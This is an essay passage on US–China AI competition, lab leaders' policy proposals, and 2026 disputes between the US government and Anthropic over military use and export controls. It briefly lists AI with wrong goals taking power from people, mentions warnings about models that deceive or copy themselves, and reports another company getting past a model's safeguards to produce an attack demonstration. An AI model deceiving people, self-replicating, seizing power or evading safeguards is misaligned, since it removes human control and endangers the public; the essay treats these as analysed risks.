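Unlike the 2025 blog post, the essay mentions neither democracy nor China. Hassabis thought the United States should go first because of its "economic and technical standing". Another government could accept this practical reason without agreeing that its own political system is inferior. He had referred to democracies at the G7 a few weeks earlier, so he may have chosen different words for a wider audience.

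Critics doubted that the body would be independent. The Next Web's *Demis Hassabis wants a Wall Street-style referee for AI* asked whether an organization that the labs pay for could tell them to stop. Hassabis's answer was a board with a majority of independent members, including winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize. FINRA punishes the brokers who fund it, which suggests that an industry-funded regulator can still be effective. But FINRA disciplines one firm at a time, usually for cheating customers, which benefits the rest of the industry. A general slowdown would hurt every lab that funds the body, so its funding would be more secure if the law fixed the fees.

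The plan is weakest outside the United States. ITPro's *Google DeepMind boss Demis Hassabis issues call to action on AI safety* pointed out that foreign companies' only reason to submit their models would be access to the American market. That is a strong reason for a European company with American customers, but a weaker one for a Chinese lab that earns most of its money at home. It matters least for open models, because American regulators could stop cloud companies from offering a Chinese open model but couldn't take back copies people had already downloaded.

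Yet open models were one of Hassabis's main worries. He told Axios that within 18 months they might have dangerous biological and nuclear capabilities that no government could control. An American test could delay the release of Google's next model by a month and have no effect on a Chinese model with the same abilities. The Chinese government would have to require its own tests to prevent that, so the plan still depends on the cooperation that Hassabis had found difficult to get.

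After the G7 meeting, China called for a global AI organization open to all countries, according to ITPro. This was closer in form to what Hassabis had proposed in 2023 than his American standards body was.

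## Whether China was racing to build AGI

Altman and Amodei both assumed there was a capable rival that would use AGI to dominate other countries. In 2024, Altman's evidence about China was the goal it set in 2017 of leading in AI by 2030, which is not the same as wanting AGI. Amodei said more about what China could do with powerful AI than about whether its leaders were trying to build it.

According to Alvin Graylin's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, Washington's strategy rests on the belief that the United States is in a decisive race with China for AGI, that the winner gains a permanent advantage, and that the only rational response is to go as fast as possible while denying China chips. Graylin thinks the competition is real but this account of it is incomplete. The account combines three claims about China, and each needs its own evidence.

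| Claim | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| China competes in AI | National targets, heavy spending, strong models | Shrinking budgets, models that fall far behind |
| Its leaders seek AGI in particular | One large central project, chips gathered in a few huge clusters, officials who expect human-level AI soon | Money spread over many uses, officials who mean ordinary general-purpose software |
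| They expect AGI to bring lasting dominance | Speeches or internal papers about a decisive lead, secrecy around the best models | Free publication of the best models, plans that put AI in the same class as electricity |

Public evidence is better for judging whether China was competing in AI than whether it sought dominance through AGI, because a government that expected AGI to give it power over everyone else would have reason to keep quiet about it. Construction would be harder to hide, since satellites can photograph data centers and power plants.

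### Where the race story came from

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge professor who studies the risks of advanced AI, argued in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025) that the story of a US-China race for global dominance began as a fiction and largely remained one. He said a race needs at least two competitors trying to win, and he found the strong version of the story almost only in the West. He thought the real race to AGI was between mostly American companies, and that many of the people warning about China stood to benefit.

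He thought it plausible that AI could at some point let the leading country keep its advantage indefinitely, but he saw no sign that China was racing to gain that advantage.

In September 2025, Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke, an independent researcher, published *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are* in The Wire China. They reported that most of China's influential policy advisers doubted that AGI was imminent and thought current methods were promising but probably not enough to reach it. China's leaders had not made AGI a national target. When Chinese models began to match Western ones in 2024, the government responded by pushing businesses to adopt AI. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke saw no sign of a project like the Manhattan Project.

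Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* (2026), by one of his co-authors on a later paper, tells the American side of the story, starting in 2017, when China published its plan to lead in AI. According to the New Yorker, Altman met privately with American intelligence officials that year, described a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said OpenAI would need billions in public money to compete with it. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. OpenAI's Charter, published in 2018, did not name China or any other country.

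A story can benefit the people who tell it and still be true. The physicists who urged President Roosevelt to look into an atomic bomb in 1939 feared that Germany would build one. Germany's program turned out to be small and never came close to producing a bomb, but the physicists couldn't have known that.

The evidence about China therefore matters more than the story's origins. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) quotes Ó hÉigeartaigh as finding that "neither public rhetoric, nor publicly available evidence" about investment supports the idea that China is racing to build AGI. These public sources might not reveal a secret program.

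Later papers that reach the same conclusion are not fully independent of his. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum relied on him for this point. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) did too in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, though they also noted that neither country had imposed the secrecy of the nuclear arms race. A better check is ChinaTalk's *An anon asks the question*, from April 2025, which stages a debate between someone who believes China is racing to build AGI and a skeptic. The skeptic wins, especially on government policy, but the article warns that things could change quickly.

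### State plans, money and founders

In a 2017 plan, China's State Council aimed to make the country the world's main center of AI innovation by 2030. People who argue that China was racing to build AGI start with this plan, and Lehane used the 2030 date in OpenAI's submission to the White House. But the goal was for AI in general, and Beijing's priorities in 2017 were facial recognition, surveillance, self-driving cars and factory automation.

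Chinese investment commitments leave little doubt that the country competes in AI. In January 2025 the Bank of China announced 1 trillion yuan, about $140 billion, for AI over five years, and its chairman described large AI models as a pillar of national security. Alibaba then committed about $52 billion to cloud and AI hardware over three years.

These Chinese investments are weaker evidence of a race to build AGI. The bank's funding comes to $28 billion a year and also covers robots, biomanufacturing, new materials and low-altitude aircraft, while Stargate's backers intended to spend about $100 billion a year on computing. Alibaba planned to spend $17.5 billion a year, compared with the $75.6 billion Microsoft spent in 2024. China's industry ministry grouped AGI with the metaverse. When it included AGI in a funding round, the projects aimed for data centers with 1,024 chips each, while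 American companies were building clusters of 100,000.

American export controls make this evidence harder to interpret, because a country that can't get enough chips may look like it doesn't want them. ChinaTalk's skeptic responds that China added more than a million AI chips in 2024 but spread them across small clusters, many of which were underused. A government determined to build AGI would probably have tried to concentrate them.

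Chinese founders sounded much more like Altman. DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng said, "Our destination is AGI." Yang Zhilin of Moonshot called AGI the only meaningful thing to do in the next ten years, and Tang Jie of Zhipu spoke of research on superintelligence. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, called AGI the company's ultimate goal in early 2025. By September he considered AGI a certainty and had moved the goal to superintelligence, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy*. Robin Li of Baidu disagreed, saying the best AI was still far from AGI and nobody knew how to get there.

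These statements show that some Chinese companies want AGI, but not that they want it for national power. Wu's argument was commercial. He said that wages make up half of the world's GDP, so AI that could do most human work would create the world's largest industry. In *Inside China's Giant AGI Wiki*, Qian describes an "AGI Bar" in Shanghai with jokes about the hype, and advises anyone asking whether China takes AGI seriously to first specify what they mean by "AGI" and whom they mean by "China".

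Founders do have some ties to the state. Liang met both Premier Li Qiang and Xi Jinping in early 2025, and Amadori and colleagues cite reports that the authorities told leading AI figures to avoid traveling to the United States. By summer 2026 the state owned part of DeepSeek, according to Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*. Investors expected the government to guarantee the company's long-term success. But Chinese labs described AGI as AI "smart enough to do human work" and as one long-term goal among several.

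Beijing has also been willing to slow its companies down. Baidu demonstrated its chatbot in March 2023 but could not release it to the public until months later, when regulators had finished their rules and granted a license.

### How Chinese officials write about AGI

Chinese officials have rarely used the term AGI in national policy, and their wording has changed only slightly.

| Date | Occasion | Wording |
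|---|---|---|
| July 2017 | Plan for a new generation of AI | Leadership in AI by 2030, with one passing reference to models of general AI |
| Spring 2023 | Politburo meeting | Support for developing general AI |
| April 2025 | Xi's remarks to the Politburo on AI | A call to "win the advantage" in AI, with no mention of AGI |
| August 2025 | "AI+" policy | Adoption of AI across the economy, with milestones for 2027, 2030 and 2035 and no mention of AGI |
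| March 2026 | 15th Five-Year Plan | A promise to "explore development paths" for general AI |

The Chinese term for AGI, *tongyong rengong zhineng*, can mean AI that matches people at everything, but it is literally closer to "general-purpose AI", software that can do many different tasks. A few months after the Politburo used the term in 2023, an article in the party newspaper People's Daily explained it in the second sense. William Hannas and Huey-Meei Chang of Georgetown University take China's "quest for artificial general intelligence" more seriously. In CSET's *Chinese artificial general intelligence myths and misinformation*, they count misunderstandings of the term among the myths about Chinese AGI.

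The English term is hardly clearer. Altman's 2025 definition, a system that can tackle complex problems at human level in many fields, is close to general-purpose AI, and China's leaders may well have wanted AGI in that sense since 2023. Their wording is much weaker evidence that they wanted AGI as Hassabis defines it, which requires every human cognitive ability.

The Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research group, made the strongest contrary case in October 2025, arguing that Beijing treats frontier research and wide adoption as parts of one strategy, so a policy about adoption doesn't show indifference to AGI. Xi told the Politburo in 2018 that AI was key to seizing the initiative in global technological competition, and urged scientists to enter the field's unexplored frontiers. In June 2025 the industry ministry told its departments to coordinate work on both general-purpose and industry-specific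 models.

This reading makes sense of a lot of Chinese policy, but it is hard to disprove. If a plan to put AI in factories counts as part of an AGI strategy without mentioning AGI, almost any AI policy would count. The Jamestown brief had called the April 2025 session a tacit endorsement, but Kyle Chan, a China specialist at Brookings, pointed out in his newsletter High Capacity in February 2026 that Xi did not mention AGI there.

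The brief is more convincing about cities and provinces. In 2020 Beijing's city government and two national ministries backed a new institute for general AI, which aimed to build agents with humanlike core cognitive abilities. The city promised in 2023 to explore new paths toward AGI, and Shanghai announced its own AGI program in April 2025. So parts of the Chinese state do fund research on AGI in something like the Western sense. But the director of the Beijing institute, Zhu Songchun, doubts that larger language models will lead to AGI and thinks AGI needs a body that can act in the physical world. His institute is working toward AGI without joining the contest over computing power that Amodei described.

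The clearest change came in the Five-Year Plan of March 2026, which Trivium China's *15th Five-Year Plan puts AI at center of digital economy agenda* (2026) called the first consequential national policy document to mention AGI. The mention comes at the end of a sentence about other kinds of AI, and a post on the forum LessWrong, *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan*, noted that it takes up less than half a sentence of a 140-page document. One commenter replied that five-year plans usually shape the criteria for promoting officials, so even half a sentence may lead ambitious officials to start AGI projects. But the plan's verb for AGI is "explore", which is weak for a government that promised "extraordinary measures" elsewhere in the same plan to lead in AI and quantum technology, as MIT FutureTech's *China intensifies push to become world leader in tech and AI* (2026)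 reported.

The plan is mostly about adoption, according to the German Marshall Fund's *China's Next Technology Push*. The defense intelligence publisher Janes reported that it also prioritizes "intelligentised" warfare, with more AI, autonomous systems and networked information. China wants AI to make its military stronger, but drones and battlefield networks don't require AGI.

### Warnings and proposals for global rules

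Wasil and Durgin (2024), in *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance*, collected public statements from both countries about the dangers of AGI. Such statements from Chinese leaders would suggest that they did not see AGI only as a prize. Wasil and Durgin searched for the Chinese term for AGI, used the results to find related terms such as "existential risk" and "alignment", and searched again. They favored statements by officials, senior academics and people likely to advise governments. Durgin, who is fluent in Chinese, translated statements that had no English version. They used a similar procedure for American statements, focusing on policymakers and testimony to Congress.

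People in China and the United States voiced the same fears about AI. Computer scientists at Peking University wrote that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, would by default end in catastrophe. A Chinese standards committee told companies to be careful with models that could deceive people or copy themselves. American witnesses warned Congress about loss of control. Unlike the American witnesses, the Chinese committee also worried about chatbots that might encourage users to overthrow the socialist system.

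The study shows that some influential people in China take extreme risks seriously, but it can't show how many do, because Wasil and Durgin looked for statements that acknowledged such risks and did not try to be comprehensive. A search for ambitious statements about AGI would have found those by Liang and Yang instead. All the Chinese government statements quoted in the study come from two documents, the committee's security standard and China's 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative.

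In that initiative, China supported United Nations talks on an international institution to govern AI. It also called for testing based on a system's level of risk, and for every country to share in AI's benefits. In February 2025, Chinese experts launched a counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes with their government's support. That July, days after the Trump administration published its plan for winning the race, Li Qiang presented a Chinese plan for global AI governance that included common technical standards. The cooperation organization that 29 countries later agreed to set up is part of the same effort.

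Proposals like these are weak evidence of restraint. In 1946 the Soviet Union proposed a treaty to ban nuclear weapons while its own scientists were building a bomb. A country that is behind also gains from rules that slow the leader and from shared AI knowledge, which China's initiative called for. But the proposals give other governments a way to test China's aims. If China refused inspections under rules it had asked for, that would be much better evidence of those aims than the speeches are.

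### The argument of "Against Racing to AGI"

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that a country is racing only if its decisions about advanced AI are driven mainly by the wish to reach AGI before anyone else. A race also needs a finish line, such as a decisive advantage over all rivals. Without one, they write, a country that comes second can still catch up, and the contest is no more a race than GDP growth is.

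By this definition, they saw no race in July 2025. Governments were investing relatively little in the most advanced systems, researchers still moved between leading labs and countries, and many leading models had public weights. The Chinese state's stake in DeepSeek has since weakened some of this evidence. American policy was also inconsistent with racing. Rendall and colleagues point out that a government determined to win would hardly have kept loosening its controls on chip sales to China.

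Their main argument is that racing would be a mistake even for the likely winner. They list five ways AGI could cause a catastrophe:

- AI with the wrong goals takes power from people.
- A person or group uses obedient AI to dominate everyone else.
- A country that fears losing the race starts a preventive war.
- Rapid changes destabilize society until it collapses.
- People gradually hand over so much to AI that they lose control, even though each system does what its users want.

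Supporters of racing often answer that technical research will make AI safe. If it succeeded, it would remove the first danger, but the others would still require laws, treaties and time for institutions to adapt. Better models do little to speed up any of this.

Racing also undermines the technical research. If it doubles the speed of progress, researchers have half as long to study each generation of models before the next one replaces it. A test that shows a model is dangerous is also of little use to a lab that would fall too far behind if it stopped.

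The best reply is that safety researchers need powerful models to study, and that the models could soon do much of the research. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum grant that this is possible. But in a race, each lab would be tempted to use its best models to build better ones, so the extra research capacity might not go to safety.

### How a false belief about a race can come true

They illustrate their argument with a game between two countries, each of which can race or hold back. The table below shows one country's payoffs, and its rival faces the same choices. The first three rows are theirs. The last row, added here, subtracts one more point from the payoff for racing alone, because a lone racer could also lose control of its AI or provoke an attack.

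| Assumption | Both hold back | Race alone | Hold back alone | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The winner dominates | 3 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| A two-sided race is also very dangerous | 3 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| Dominance is doubtful as well | 3 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Racing alone is dangerous too | 3 | 2 | 0 | 1 |

In the first two rows, a country does better by racing whether or not its rival is actually racing. Both countries therefore race and end up worse off than if both had held back, which is the classic prisoner's dilemma.

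Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy in the row where dominance is doubtful. This is only barely true, because a country does equally well by racing or holding back if its rival holds back, and better by racing if its rival races. Even a slight suspicion that the rival will race therefore favors racing, so they need their further argument that a country's restraint makes its rival less likely to race.

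If racing is dangerous even when the rival holds back, each country's best choice depends on how likely it thinks its rival is to race. Suppose a government puts that chance at 20%. Holding back is worth 0.8 × 3 = 2.4 on average, and racing is worth 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 1 = 1.8, so the government holds back. Racing is the better choice if the chance is above 50%.

Now suppose the country's advisers convince it that its rival is 70% likely to race, although the rival has no plans to. Holding back is then worth only 0.9 and racing 1.3, so the country races. The rival sees the new data centers, becomes certain that it is facing a race, and joins in, because it would get 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. Both countries get 1 instead of 3, and the advisers can cite the rival's new program as proof that they were right, although their mistaken belief led to it.

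Samm Sacks of the think tank New America was at a conference in Shanghai when the Trump administration published its AI Action Plan, which opens by announcing a race for global dominance. According to Transformer, a Chinese participant there said the plan made it very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails. One remark is limited evidence, but it suggests that American talk of a race could weaken the people in China who favor restraint.

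The example also shows when it matters whether China was racing. Aschenbrenner, who expected the winner to gain decisive power, would have had reason to race even if China had no AGI program. But Amodei's argument at Davos, that the labs couldn't slow down because of their foreign rivals, depends on what China is doing. Someone who reasons this way could do great harm by overestimating China's commitment. Underestimating it is also dangerous, because a country that holds back alone gets 0, the worst result in the table.

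### What the evidence supports

China was competing in AI well before Altman's op-ed, and its spending and models have since made this even clearer. Altman and Amodei were right about this throughout.

There was little evidence in 2024 or 2025 that China's national leaders were seeking AGI in the sense Amodei had in mind. Several lab founders and a few local governments were seeking it, but the state had not gathered the chips or money for a national project. Since March 2026 there has been some evidence of interest from the leadership, in the form of a promise to explore AGI, but this is well short of a race to build it.

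No public evidence from these years shows that Chinese leaders expected AGI to bring lasting dominance. Xi's calls to win the advantage in AI are as consistent with ordinary technological rivalry as with that expectation.

Amodei could reply that China's present intentions matter less than its abilities. A Chinese company might build AGI to make money, and the government could then take it over. Leaders can also change their minds much faster than a country can build data centers or chip factories. This is a good argument for taking precautions, possibly including chip controls, before China commits to building AGI, but it does not support the stronger claim that American labs can't slow down because China's government is already racing them.

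## What each framing asked of the state, and what the state did

China's government was not clearly racing to build AGI, but the US government still had to decide how to respond to the labs' requests. The table compares the main texts from 2023 to 2025, and its last column lists the jobs each text proposed for the state.

| Text | Threat | What needs protection | Remedy | Jobs for the state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
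| Altman's op-ed, July 2024 | Authoritarian governments that use AI to expand their power | A future in which AI's benefits spread widely | A US-led coalition that builds faster | Build infrastructure with companies, help guard their secrets, clarify chip export rules, lead a coalition, negotiate global norms |
| Amodei's entente proposal, October 2024 | Autocracies that overpower democracies or repress their own people | Democracy and human rights | Military superiority, then a bargain with rivals | Lead a coalition, withhold chips, use AI for defense |
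| Amodei's two chip texts, January 2025 | A China with AI as good as America's | The lead of the United States and its allies | Strict export controls | Withhold chips and track where they go |
| OpenAI's submission, March 2025 | The Chinese Communist Party, and state laws at home | American leadership and "freedom of intelligence" | More power plants, more exports, fewer rules | Finance infrastructure, buy AI, promote it abroad, override state laws |
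| Anthropic's submission, March 2025 | Rivals with powerful AI, stolen models, biological weapons | America's lead and public safety | Testing, lab security, tighter chip controls | Test models, guard secrets, withhold chips, speed up permits, buy AI |
| Google's submission, March 2025 | Foreign competition and conflicting rules | American innovation | One set of light federal rules | Speed up permits, buy AI, override state laws |
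| Hassabis's calls for cooperation, 2023–2025 | The technology itself, and countries competing over it | Society everywhere | International research and inspection | Join international bodies and regulate |
| Hassabis and Manyika's post, February 2025 | A more dangerous, competitive world | Freedom, equality and human rights | Leadership by democracies | Work with companies, including on national security |

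### Private labs with public help

In every row, private companies keep building the models, and nobody asked for state ownership. Altman and his co-founders had come closest in 2023, when they suggested that governments might set up a joint project for existing efforts to join, but Altman dropped the idea from his op-ed. The joint laboratory that Hassabis proposed in 2023 would have studied safety while companies continued their own work. Aschenbrenner did expect a government AGI project, but he did not run a lab that the government might have absorbed.

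The loans and purchase guarantees OpenAI requested would have put public money at risk while ownership stayed private. Governments often support power plants this way, but the arrangement fits poorly with the claim that AGI will decide which political system prevails. When the United States believed something similar about nuclear weapons, it owned the plants that made the material for them.

The leaders disagreed mainly about the remedy. OpenAI wanted to spread American technology, Amodei wanted to withhold chips, and Hassabis wanted common rules. The Next Web's *Sam Altman renews his 'democratic AI' pitch* slightly overstates the contrast between Altman, who would spread AI in order to win, and Amodei, who would withhold chips, because OpenAI also supported chip controls against China. The two companies differed more about countries such as Malaysia, which OpenAI wanted to sell to freely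 and Anthropic wanted to watch closely. OpenAI's openness also had limits. It released two open-weight models in August 2025, its first in years, but The Next Web noted its absence from an industry letter backing American open models.

The Trump administration favored spreading American technology over the other remedies. At a summit in India in February 2026, Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, promoted American AI to allies and spoke of "the rejection of global governance", according to the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026). The administration was therefore unlikely to support the international bodies Hassabis proposed. It changed its position on chips several times.

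### The government's power over the labs

A government that believes AI will decide the balance of power has a reason to control the people who build it. It already controls weapons makers, who build to the military's specifications and need permission to sell abroad. The labs wanted Washington to see their models as strategic assets, but in 2024 and 2025 their leaders wrote little about what would happen if it did, such as whether the government could demand a use that a lab had refused or stop a lab from releasing a model.

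OpenAI's March 2025 definition of democratic AI included preventing governments from using AI to amass power, but provided no way to enforce that principle. Amodei had been fairly optimistic about AI's effect on democratic institutions. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had explained what it would do if its own government used AI to amass power.

The labs had also asked the government to use powers it could also use against them. OpenAI wanted officials to invoke the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law, so that data centers would get turbines ahead of other customers. Anthropic's Dario Amodei wanted stronger export controls. In 2026 officials threatened to use the Defense Production Act against Anthropic, and they used export controls against it.

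### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), Amodei wrote that Anthropic was the first frontier lab to put its models on the government's classified networks. The Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, used Claude for intelligence analysis, planning and cyber operations. Its contracts with Anthropic had never covered mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without a person involved.

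By February 2026 the department was insisting that AI companies accept "any lawful use". Amodei refused on February 26. He objected to surveillance on principle. The government can legally buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could combine them into a detailed picture of anyone's life, so a promise to obey the law would do little to prevent such surveillance. He objected to autonomous weapons mostly for practical reasons. He thought they might prove critical to national defense, but that current models were too unreliable to control them. He had offered to help the department improve their reliability, but it had not accepted.

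According to *The Pentagon Designated Anthropic as a 'Supply Chain Risk'* (2026), the administration answered that Anthropic's exceptions amounted to a company making military policy in place of the government and the American people. This argument is serious because nobody elected Amodei, and he agreed that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions. But a supplier that won't sell for one purpose leaves the government free to buy from someone else, and Amodei offered to help with a smooth transition if it did.

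According to Amodei, the department went further, threatening to label Anthropic a "supply chain risk" and to use the Defense Production Act to force the safeguards' removal. He called these threats contradictory, because the first treated Claude as a danger and the second treated it as essential. A government could coherently believe both, since relying on an essential supplier that may refuse is a risk. But it could hardly carry out both threats, because the label would expel Claude from military systems while the Act would be used to force Anthropic to keep it there.

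On February 27, Trump announced that federal agencies would stop using Anthropic's models. Pete Hegseth, the head of the department, accused the company of "arrogance and betrayal" and wrote that no military contractor could do any business with it. Anthropic received the formal designation on March 4, becoming the first American company to publicly receive one, according to CTV News.

In *Where things stand with the Department of War* (2026), Amodei argued that the designation was much narrower than Hegseth's post. He said it applied only when a contractor used Claude directly in work for the department, and that the law required the least restrictive measure that would protect the supply chain. He said Anthropic would challenge the designation in court, and offered to keep supplying the military at nominal cost during the transition. He also apologized for the tone of a leaked internal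 message about the dispute.

OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department around the same time. OpenAI's *Our approach to government and national security partnerships* (2026) lists three contractual restrictions: the department may not use the company's technology for mass domestic surveillance, to direct autonomous weapons, or for high-stakes automated decisions. If these restrictions mean what they appear to mean, Anthropic lost its place for insisting on limits that its rival obtained. The explanation may lie in how the contract defines the terms or who settles disputes about them, which the list doesn't show. OpenAI also wrote that companies should inform such decisions but not make them alone, and it supported legislation on the riskiest military uses.

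Amodei opened his refusal with a sentence about the "existential importance" of using AI to defend democracies. This did little to help his case, because if the stakes are existential, officials can argue that a company should not hold anything back. He needed a separate argument about what a democracy must not do to its own citizens, which his 2024 proposal had largely lacked.

### The export control order of June 2026

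The next conflict began with a policy that was supposed to be voluntary. According to Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026), Trump postponed an executive order on reporting advanced models in May 2026, saying he didn't want to threaten America's lead over China. On June 2 he signed a slimmer version that invited labs to share their best models with the government up to 30 days before release and expressly did not authorize mandatory licensing. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, had secured that restriction.

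A week later, Anthropic released one underlying model in two versions. Fable 5, for the general public, had strong safeguards against hacking, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a small group of partners for defensive work. On June 12, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic to get a license before giving any foreign national, including its own employees in the United States, access to either version. To comply, the company switched both off for everyone, as it announced that night in *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It later explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time.

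Lutnick wrote in his letter that officials feared military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters report. An administration official told Axios that another company had found a way around the safeguards, that Anthropic would not pause the release, and that the models had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own defenses. The other company was Amazon, which sells access to Claude through its cloud.

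These explanations are compatible but reflect different worries. The official's account would justify keeping the models from any skilled hacker, American or foreign. The law may partly explain the letter's focus on foreign spies. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), one of the two provisions Lutnick relied on concerns military intelligence in specific countries, including China and Russia. A letter based on that provision had to mention such a danger, whatever worried officials most.

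Anthropic replied that it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass, which amounted to asking Fable to read some code and fix its flaws. *Redeploying Fable 5* reports the tests Anthropic then ran. Amazon's researchers had got Fable to write one demonstration of an attack, and every other model Anthropic tried could write it too, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. On this evidence, the order withheld no ability that Chinese intelligence couldn't get from a domestic model. But Anthropic was judging its own product, and officials in June could not be sure that the bypass would fail on harder tasks.

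The two sides also disagreed about what happened before the order. A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the government had tested Fable and approved its release. This could be true even if officials later asked for a pause after hearing from Amazon. In a letter published by the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026), two House Democrats and two House Republicans asked Lutnick whether Anthropic had had a chance to fix the problem first, and whether officials had tested other models by the same standard.

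The legal basis was also new. Mayer Brown noted that the Commerce Department had never before treated an AI model as a controlled technology, and that three earlier department opinions had said remote use of software was not an export. A bill to give the department power over remote access was still before Congress. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026), the department had regularly sent private letters like this to restrict chip sales to China, but never one this broad. Amodei wanted to strengthen export controls against China, and the department had used its export control powers to shut down his own company's best models.

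On June 26 Lutnick let selected organizations use Mythos again but reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Four days later he lifted the controls on both models. Sobhan's *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (2026) reported that Anthropic agreed in return to look for security risks, report malicious activity, and cooperate on protocols for these models and future ones. Lutnick could restore the controls if Anthropic broke its promises or circumstances changed. Anthropic also offered the government computing power and staff for testing.

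OpenAI agreed to a government request to show its new model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of partners before releasing it publicly. Altman called this "bad news". When OpenAI released the model more widely in July, a White House official denied that the administration had approved the release, telling Axios (2026) that "no such permission is required or granted".

The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) that the system was voluntary "in name only". It accepts that acting against Mythos might have been legitimate, but objects to a president deciding such matters in secret and without authority from Congress. Dean Ball, who had helped write the Action Plan, called the result of a White House request to Anthropic over Mythos "an informal, highly improvised licensing regime", as quoted in Transformer's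 *Government control of AI has begun*. OpenAI was legally free to refuse the government's request, but refusing was a large gamble because the administration had just forced a competitor's models off the market. Fortune (2026) reported that the government finished its framework for voluntary reviews in August and did not publish it.

The order also undermined the coalition that Altman and Amodei had wanted. It made no exception for allies, and some European lawmakers called Washington's power over the models a "kill switch", Sobhan wrote. They took it as a reason for the European Union to secure its own AI. If Washington wants allies to depend on American AI, it has to convince them that it won't suddenly cut them off.

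### The White House accord of September 2026

On September 29, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page agreement that Trump called "morally binding". *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) described the agreement as voluntary. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) described it as Washington's answer to a series of alarming safety failures. The accord calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards.

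Trump praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing", and Sacks wrote that they were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Amodei signed the accord but told reporters it was only "a start". The accord mentions possible future "laws or regulations" without describing them.

This is close to the voluntary partnership OpenAI proposed in March 2025, but without the protection from state laws that OpenAI wanted in exchange. It is much weaker than the regulator Amodei proposed in June or the standards body Hassabis proposed in July, either of which could eventually have kept a dangerous model off the market.

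The accord also left the main question from June open. The companies promised to check themselves, but neither they nor the public learned when the government would step in. Under these voluntary rules, the government can still act very forcefully against a single company. For a lab planning a release, that may be harder to plan around than a strict law, which would at least specify what the lab has to do. Anthropic had asked for binding rules that applied equally to every frontier lab, and by then OpenAI also wanted mandatory national regulation.

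### What the companies stood to gain

Of the framings, OpenAI's best suited the company behind it. Cheaper electricity, public loans, larger export markets and relief from state laws would have helped its business, and almost nothing in its March 2025 submission would have burdened it much. OpenAI also gained an agreement with the Pentagon as Anthropic was losing its place there. However, OpenAI had proposed mandatory inspections of itself in 2023, and in 2026 it supported legal limits on military AI that would also bind it.

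Anthropic would benefit if chip controls held back its Chinese competitors, but it also made choices that hurt its business. Amodei said that cutting off companies linked to the Chinese Communist Party cost it several hundred million dollars in revenue. In the Pentagon dispute, Anthropic lost its place in federal systems and was given a label that might frighten other customers. A public stand on principle can also attract customers and employees, so these choices don't prove a pure motive. More strikingly, on the night it lost access to its own models, Anthropic repeated that the government "should have the ability to block unsafe deployments", provided that this happened through a fair and transparent legal process.

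Sacks saw such proposals as "regulatory capture", in which large companies support rules that their smaller rivals can't afford to follow. This happens in other industries, but whether it would happen here depends on which companies the rules cover. Amodei's and Hassabis's proposals both exempted weaker models, which would spare most small companies. The proposals could still make it harder for a new company to join the leaders.

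Google opened a market for itself when it dropped its ban on weapons work, so Hassabis's claim that democracies needed defending also served the company's commercial interests. But he had earlier obtained a pledge from Google that kept DeepMind's technology out of that market. The standards body he proposed in 2026 could have delayed Google's own models, although the industry would have funded it and might have gained influence over it.

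None of this shows whether the three men were right or meant what they wrote. A lab leader who sincerely believed that AGI would decide which countries hold power would ask for power plants, chip controls and government contracts, but so would a cynic. Requests that go against a lab's own interests are better evidence of sincerity, but Amodei could have sincerely believed what he wrote about China's plans and still been wrong.

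A company's interest matters most when outsiders can't check its claims. Almost nobody can check Amodei's account of what it cost to train Claude, or a lab's private estimate of how close it is to AGI, whereas anyone with access to Kimi K2.7 can test whether it writes the same attack demonstration as Fable.

### Whether the framing caused the state to act

The lab leaders' framing came before all three events of 2026, but there is little evidence that it caused any of them. The broader policy didn't start with their texts. The first chip controls came earlier, and OpenAI's submission quoted Trump's own order on AI dominance. GovCIO Media's *White House Unveils AI Action Plan to Secure Global Dominance* quotes Trump writing in the July 2025 Action Plan that breakthroughs in technologies such as AI could "reshape the global balance of power". By then the labs and the White House sounded very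 alike, but the labs may have borrowed from the White House as much as it borrowed from them.

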